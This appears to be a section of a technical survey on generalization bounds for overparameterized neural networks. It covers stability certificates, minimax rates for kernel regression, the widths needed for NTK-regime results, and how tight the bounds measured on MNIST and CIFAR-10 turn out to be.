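Katende (2026), in *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, asks when stability can explain the success of models that fit their training data exactly. He compares the predictors from two training runs instead of their weights. His discrepancy d_t must be large enough that c·d_t bounds the difference in loss at every test point, for some constant c. If it satisfies

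d_{t+1} ≤ a_t d_t + b_t

then unrolling the recursion, as in the proofs for wide networks, bounds the final discrepancy. Katende calls this bound the stability certificate. His first theorem shows that the expected gap is at most c times the expected certificate, taking the worst replacement for each sample.

Katende's second theorem states that some interpolating learners have small excess risk even though their certificate stays above a positive constant with positive probability. The proof uses results on benign overfitting in linear regression, where the minimum-norm interpolant fits noisy labels and still predicts well. Replacing one example can still change the prediction at some rare input by a fixed amount. The theorem shows only that such cases exist, without giving an explicit distribution or a value for the constant. Katende also discusses kernel interpolation and maximum-margin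 classification but doesn't prove a corresponding theorem for either.

These learners generalize in the sense that their excess risk is small, but their generalization gap is large. Negrea and colleagues analyze the same regression setting with noise variance σ², where the interpolant's population loss, and therefore its gap, approaches σ². Katende's first theorem implies that the certificate cannot be small on average in this case.

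Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier separates stability from generalization more clearly, because its generalization gap is actually small. Replacing one training example can change its error at a flipped test point by 1, so Katende's certificate would have to be at least 1/c for this classifier.

Katende's experiments do not provide a further example. They use linear regression with 256 training examples and 512 coordinates. Shuffling the labels left the test error at 0.060 and lowered the certificate from 0.022 to 0.018. With either set of labels, gradient descent ended with a training error of about 0.064, close to the noise variance of 0.0625, so it was far from fitting the data exactly. Only the runs with Adam, an optimizer that adapts its step size to each weight, came close. Their certificate was about 28, and they had the highest test error, 0.22.

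## How tight are the bounds, in theory and on trained networks?

For classification, no method can improve on the order 1/(γ²n) by more than logarithmic factors, although the constants in the theorems are far from the best possible. For regression, stability bounds achieve the best possible rate on only some classes of problems. On image data, the stability bound is well below 1, but the trained networks were much too narrow for the theorem behind it to apply.

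### The best possible rate for separable data

A small example shows why the order 1/(γ²n) is optimal. It has k orthonormal inputs, each with a label fixed in advance by a coin flip. One input has probability 1 − (k − 1)/n, and each of the others has probability 1/n.

1. A sample of n examples misses a given rare input with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 0.37.
2. The sample then contains no information about that input's label. Whatever the network outputs there, its logistic loss averaged over the two possible labels is at least log 2.
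3. The rare inputs have a total probability of (k − 1)/n, so the expected population loss of any method is at least about 0.25(k − 1)/n.

The kernel of a two-layer network contains the factor ⟨x, x′⟩, so orthonormal inputs have orthogonal gradient features. If there are k such inputs and their features have length b, the NTK margin is γ = b/√k. The population loss is therefore at least about 0.25b²/(γ²n), which matches the upper bound of Taheri and Thrampoulidis up to constants and a factor of log²T.

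Those factors are large. In the earlier softplus example with γ = 0.1 and n = 10⁷, the theorem guarantees a population loss below 0.09. With b = 0.54, the lower bound is about 7 × 10⁻⁷, more than 100,000 times smaller. The (2C + log T)² term contributes a factor of about 330 to this gap, and constants contribute the rest.

### How far two runs must separate

The convex bound 2G²ηT/n is also tight up to a constant factor. Suppose the loss is −⟨w, z⟩, where z is a random vector of length G with mean zero. The gradient does not depend on w, so gradient descent ends at w₀ + ηT·z̄, where z̄ is the sample mean. Replacing one sample z with −z moves the final weights by 2GηT/n, the most that the convex argument allows. The population loss is zero for all weights, and the expected training loss is −G²ηT/n because the w₀ term has mean zero. The expected gap is therefore G²ηT/n, half the bound.

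A linearized network trained on random labels behaves in the same way early in training. When the output f is near zero, the logistic loss is approximately log 2 − y·f/2, so the generalization gap grows like b²ηT/(4n) while the outputs stay small. A bound that ignores the labels must therefore grow with training time.

### Minimax rates for regression

In the excess risk bound of Lei, Jin and Ying, the noise term ηT/n and the approximation term (ηT)^(−α) balance at ηT = n^(1/(1+α)), which gives a rate of n^(−α/(1+α)).

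We can judge this rate by comparing it with the minimax rate, the smallest worst-case excess risk that any method can guarantee on a class of problems. For kernel regression, two numbers describe the class. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of the kernel over the whole input distribution. The eigenvalues of K/n approach these values as n grows.

- **Smoothness β.** The target's component along the k-th eigenfunction is λ_k^β times a coefficient, and the squares of these coefficients have a bounded sum. If β is at least 1/2, the linearized network can represent the target with weights at a bounded distance from w₀.
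- **Capacity ν.** The effective dimension N = Σ_k λ_k/(λ_k + 1/(ηT)) grows no faster than (ηT)^ν, with ν between 0 and 1. It roughly counts the directions that gradient descent has had time to learn.

Gradient descent on a kernel machine has excess risk of order (ηT)^ν/n + (ηT)^(−2β), up to logarithms and smaller terms. The first term comes from fitting noise, and the second from the part of the target not yet learned. Setting ηT = n^(1/(2β+ν)) balances them and gives the minimax rate n^(−2β/(2β+ν)) when 2β + ν > 1.

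In the kernel setting, α equals 2β for β ≤ 1/2 and 1 for larger β. When ν = 1 and β ≤ 1/2, the stability rate is therefore n^(−2β/(2β+1)), which is the minimax rate. At β = 1/2, this rate is 1/√n.

Stability gives a looser bound when the eigenvalues decay quickly, because its noise term contains the full training time ηT instead of the effective dimension N. With eigenvalues 1, 1/4, 1/9, … and ηT = 100, N is about 15. Part of the looseness comes from measuring stability by weight distance. In the linear model, noise separates the two runs by a distance of order √(ηT·N)/n, and converting this distance to a bound on the gap preserves that order. Even an exact calculation of the distance would therefore give a factor of about 39 here, instead of 15.

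The difference between the minimax and stability rates can be small in high dimensions. For two-layer ReLU networks and inputs spread evenly over a sphere, ν is (d − 1)/d. At β = 1/2, the minimax rate is n^(−5/9) for d = 5 and n^(−0.503) for d = 100. The difference is larger for very smooth targets. With β = ν = 1 and a million examples, the minimax rate is 10⁻⁴ and the stability rate is 10⁻³, ignoring constants.

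### The width each rate needs

A network achieves the kernel rate if its output stays close enough to the kernel machine's. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for smooth deep networks by comparing the network with its linearization, the linearization with gradient descent on the finite-width kernel, and that kernel machine with its infinite-width limit.

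The last step uses stability to a change in the kernel rather than in a training example. If two kernels differ by at most κ at every pair of inputs, gradient descent on the same sample produces functions that differ by at most order (ηT)²κ. Ignoring depth, the random initial kernel at width m is within order √(d/m) of its limit. The squared difference between the network and the limiting kernel machine is therefore of order d(ηT)⁴/m. Keeping this at most (ηT)^(−2β) requires a width of order d(ηT)^(2β+4), times a factor exponential in depth.

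*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the companion result for ReLU. The squared difference falls only as m^(−1/3), so the power of ηT triples to 6β + 12, but the required width grows only polynomially with depth. Both proofs use the same paired initialization as Li and colleagues, so the kernel comes from the last hidden layer alone, and neither result shows that depth helps.

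*Gradient Descent Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks with Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression* (Yang and Li, 2024) studies shallow ReLU networks and assumes nothing about the input distribution except that inputs are bounded. Its stopping time depends only on the kernel's eigenvalues and the noise level. Yang and Li report that earlier results for deep ReLU networks required a width of order n²⁴. For shallow smooth networks, Zhou and colleagues credit Nguyen and Mücke with a minimax result at a much smaller width.

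The table compares the widths needed for a rate of 1/√n, which is minimax optimal for β = 1/2 and ν = 1. It omits constants and logarithms.

| Source | Method | Activation | Hidden layers | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | stability | smooth | 1 | n^1.5 |
| Nguyen and Mücke | kernel | smooth | 1 | d⁵ · n^0.5 |
| Zhou and colleagues | kernel | smooth | any | e^(O(D)) · d · n^2.5 |
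| Yang and Li | kernel | ReLU | 1 | d^2.5 · n^6.25 |
| Zhou and colleagues | kernel | ReLU | any | D¹⁴ · max(D⁸d³n^3.5, n^7.5) |

With 10,000 examples, the stability result requires about a million neurons. Nguyen and Mücke's condition requires 10⁷ neurons for d = 10 and 10¹² for d = 100, so the stability result can require fewer neurons even where both methods reach the optimal rate. But it bounds only the expected risk, while the kernel results for full-batch gradient descent hold with high probability.

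### A test of the curvature argument

The regression proofs rely on the loss having little downward curvature. If the loss were convex, its gradient would be monotone, meaning that ⟨∇L_S(u) − ∇L_S(v), u − v⟩ would never be negative. Richards and Kuzborskij tested how nearly this holds for a shallow sigmoid network. They drew inputs uniformly from a sphere in ten dimensions and labeled them using a single sigmoid neuron with random weights. They trained the network for 10,000 steps with η = 1 and repeated the experiment ten times.

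The gradients were almost monotone. At a training time of 10,000, the condition m ≥ (ηT)³ would require 10¹² neurons even ignoring constants, far more than such a simulation could use. Low curvature therefore seems to persist well beyond the range the theorem covers. But the task is easy, since one neuron can represent the target. The experiment also tests a premise of the proof rather than the generalization gap itself.

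### The stability bound on image data

Taheri and colleagues compared their bound for deep networks with the measured generalization gap. They trained networks with two hidden layers of softplus neurons on two-class problems, using the logistic loss and 500 steps of full-batch gradient descent. The bound is 2.2/n times the sum of the training losses over the T steps, or 2.2T/n times the average training loss. The last column below gives the multiplier 2.2T/n.

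| Dataset | n | Width | Step size | 2.2T/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 12,000 | 500 | 0.01 and 0.1 | 0.09 |
| FashionMNIST | 4,000 | 250 and 500 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| MNIST | 2,000 | 300 and 600 | 0.02 | 0.55 |

On FashionMNIST, both the bound and the measured gap stayed below 0.1. Taheri and colleagues call the agreement good and the bounds accurate approximations.

The bound is small largely because training is short. With 12,000 images, a network that learned nothing and kept a loss of log 2 for all 500 steps would have a bound of 0.064, so a small value is weak evidence that the bound reflects what the network has learned. If training lasted for n steps, as in the theorem's main application, the multiplier on the average training loss would be 2.2, and that loss would have to be very low for the bound to be small.

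This form of the bound also handles different step sizes poorly. The losses fall more slowly at η = 0.01 than at η = 0.1, so the bound is larger, even though the network has had only a tenth of the training time. The simplified formula lacks the factor of η that would account for this, because the derivation uses the step-size ceiling to cancel η along with the gradient norm.

Taheri and colleagues note that they could not check the width condition and that they used one training sample per setting, whereas the theorem bounds an average over samples. They therefore call the curves approximations of the bound's general behavior, not verified bounds. The MNIST results illustrate the problem with using one sample, since the measured gap was negative during part of training.

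The measured distances suggest that the networks were far too narrow to meet the theorem's width condition. In the first experiment the weights moved a distance of more than 3, and the theorem limits this distance to 3r₀, so the reference distance r₀ would have to exceed 1. The condition m ≥ 4β_D²(6r₀)¹⁶ then requires more than 10¹³ neurons if β_D is 1, but the experiment used 500. Softplus also violates the theorem's assumption that σ(0) = 0. The experiment thus suggests that the formula may work for networks that the theorem does not cover.

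### Other bounds computed on trained networks

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, combine stability with Rademacher complexity. They consider gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, and define the loss path kernel

K_T(z, z′) = ∫₀ᵀ ⟨∇ℓ(w_t; z), ∇ℓ(w_t; z′)⟩ dt

The kernel adds up how strongly a step on one example changes the loss on another. The final loss at z is exactly the initial loss minus (1/n) Σᵢ K_T(z, zᵢ). Stability shows that this kernel changes little from one sample to another, which reduces the class of functions that the Rademacher argument must cover. The main term of the resulting bound is

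Γ = (2/n) · √(L_S(w₀) − L_S(w_T)) · √(Σᵢ ∫₀ᵀ ‖∇ℓ(w_t; zᵢ)‖² dt)

Unlike the NTK, this kernel changes as the network's features change, and the formula uses only the training data. For a linear model with zero initial weights and noiseless fitting, Γ has the same order as the bound √(yᵀK⁻¹y/n) of Arora and colleagues, so it does not improve on their 1/√n rate.

One test used a softplus network with 400 hidden neurons, trained to distinguish cats from dogs in 4,000 CIFAR-10 images. A norm-based bound came to 12,557.3. Γ was far smaller, followed the measured gap closely, and rose with it as more labels were replaced with random ones. Γ also followed the gap for a ResNet-18, a standard deep image classifier, trained on all of CIFAR-10.

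The full bound adds to Γ a sampling term, 3√(log(4n/δ)/(2n)), which is about 0.13 for n = 4,000 and δ = 0.01. It also adds an error term, which is of order √(T/n) for long nonconvex training and no longer vanishes when T grows like n. For stochastic training, the corresponding term is of order T/√n, which exceeds 1 on CIFAR-10 after about 224 units of time, ignoring constants and logarithms. The experiments therefore show that Γ predicts the gap well, but they do not show that the full bound is tight.

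An earlier version of the bound, from Chen, Huang and colleagues' *Analyzing Generalization of Neural Networks through Loss Path Kernels*, was 4,690 times smaller than norm-based bounds and 55 times smaller than NTK-based ones. However, it is difficult to compute exactly because its formula takes a maximum over kernels from other possible training sets.

A bound based on uniform convergence also gives values below 1. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, measure how far a shallow network has moved by the path norm

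Σⱼ |vⱼ| · ‖wⱼ − w₀ⱼ‖

where vⱼ is the output weight of neuron j. If every |vⱼ| is 1/√m, the path norm is at most the total distance ‖w − w₀‖, with equality when all neurons move equally far. If only one neuron moves, it is smaller by a factor of √m. The bound holds with high probability for any Lipschitz activation, including ReLU, and for any training method.

They trained ReLU networks to distinguish the digits 1 and 7 in 13,007 MNIST images, and airplanes from automobiles in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The widest MNIST network had 262,144 neurons and about 268 million hidden weights. The loss was between 0 and 1, so the gap could not exceed 1. Their bound stayed below 1 even for highly overparameterized networks, which makes it informative, but it may still be much larger than the gap. Training stopped as soon as the training error fell below 0.1, which limited how far the weights could move.

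The result also depends on the initialization. One term of the bound contains the initial activations, because training may change the output weights. With standard Gaussian hidden weights, inputs of norm 1 and output weights of size 1/√m, this term is about √(m/(2n)) for ReLU, so it exceeds 1 when m > 2n. Lei and Xie used Kaiming initialization, which scales the initial weights differently.

They also prove a lower bound that matches their complexity estimate up to logarithmic factors when the class allows a large enough distance from w₀. For ReLU networks in a ball of radius r, with the output weights also free to change, the Rademacher complexity is at least of order r/√n. Proving a faster rate therefore requires more information than the size of the ball, such as the training loss, which the localized bounds use.

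### Are practical networks in the NTK regime?

Wide networks approach their kernels on simple problems. Zhou and colleagues trained smooth networks with 64 to 512 neurons per layer on a quadratic target in five dimensions. As the width grew, the networks' outputs and test error moved closer to those of the infinite-width kernel machine. The squared distance of the weights from initialization grew roughly in proportion to training time, which is the same order of growth as the upper limit in the regression proofs.

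Training may also have been close to linear in the short runs of Taheri and colleagues. A softplus network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons would have a linearization error of at most 0.07 for inputs of norm 1 if its weights moved a distance of 3.5 from initialization. This bound is only a rough guide, because their networks had a second hidden layer, which can add curvature. A small distance relative to the norm of the initial weights would not show that training was close to linear, because that norm is of order √(md) and almost any movement is small by comparison.

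Evidence suggests that the kernel description fits larger practical networks poorly. For example, the ResNet tested by Chizat and colleagues was much less accurate under lazy training. Richards and Kuzborskij cite several earlier studies suggesting that the kernel description fits only networks much wider than those in practical use.

Theory also shows that leaving the kernel regime can reduce the amount of data needed. Chen and colleagues consider a polynomial of degree p that depends on a single direction in d dimensions. Its lowest nonconstant term in the Hermite expansion, a series of polynomials suited to Gaussian inputs, has degree s. Kernel methods need on the order of d^p examples. A ReLU network whose neurons share one trainable direction can make Γ vanish with slightly more than d^(s/2+2) examples. Recovering the direction takes more data, about d^(s+2) examples at the strongest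 weight penalty for which Γ still vanishes. For d = 100, s = 2 and p = 6, recovering the direction takes about 10⁸ examples, compared with 10¹² for a kernel method.
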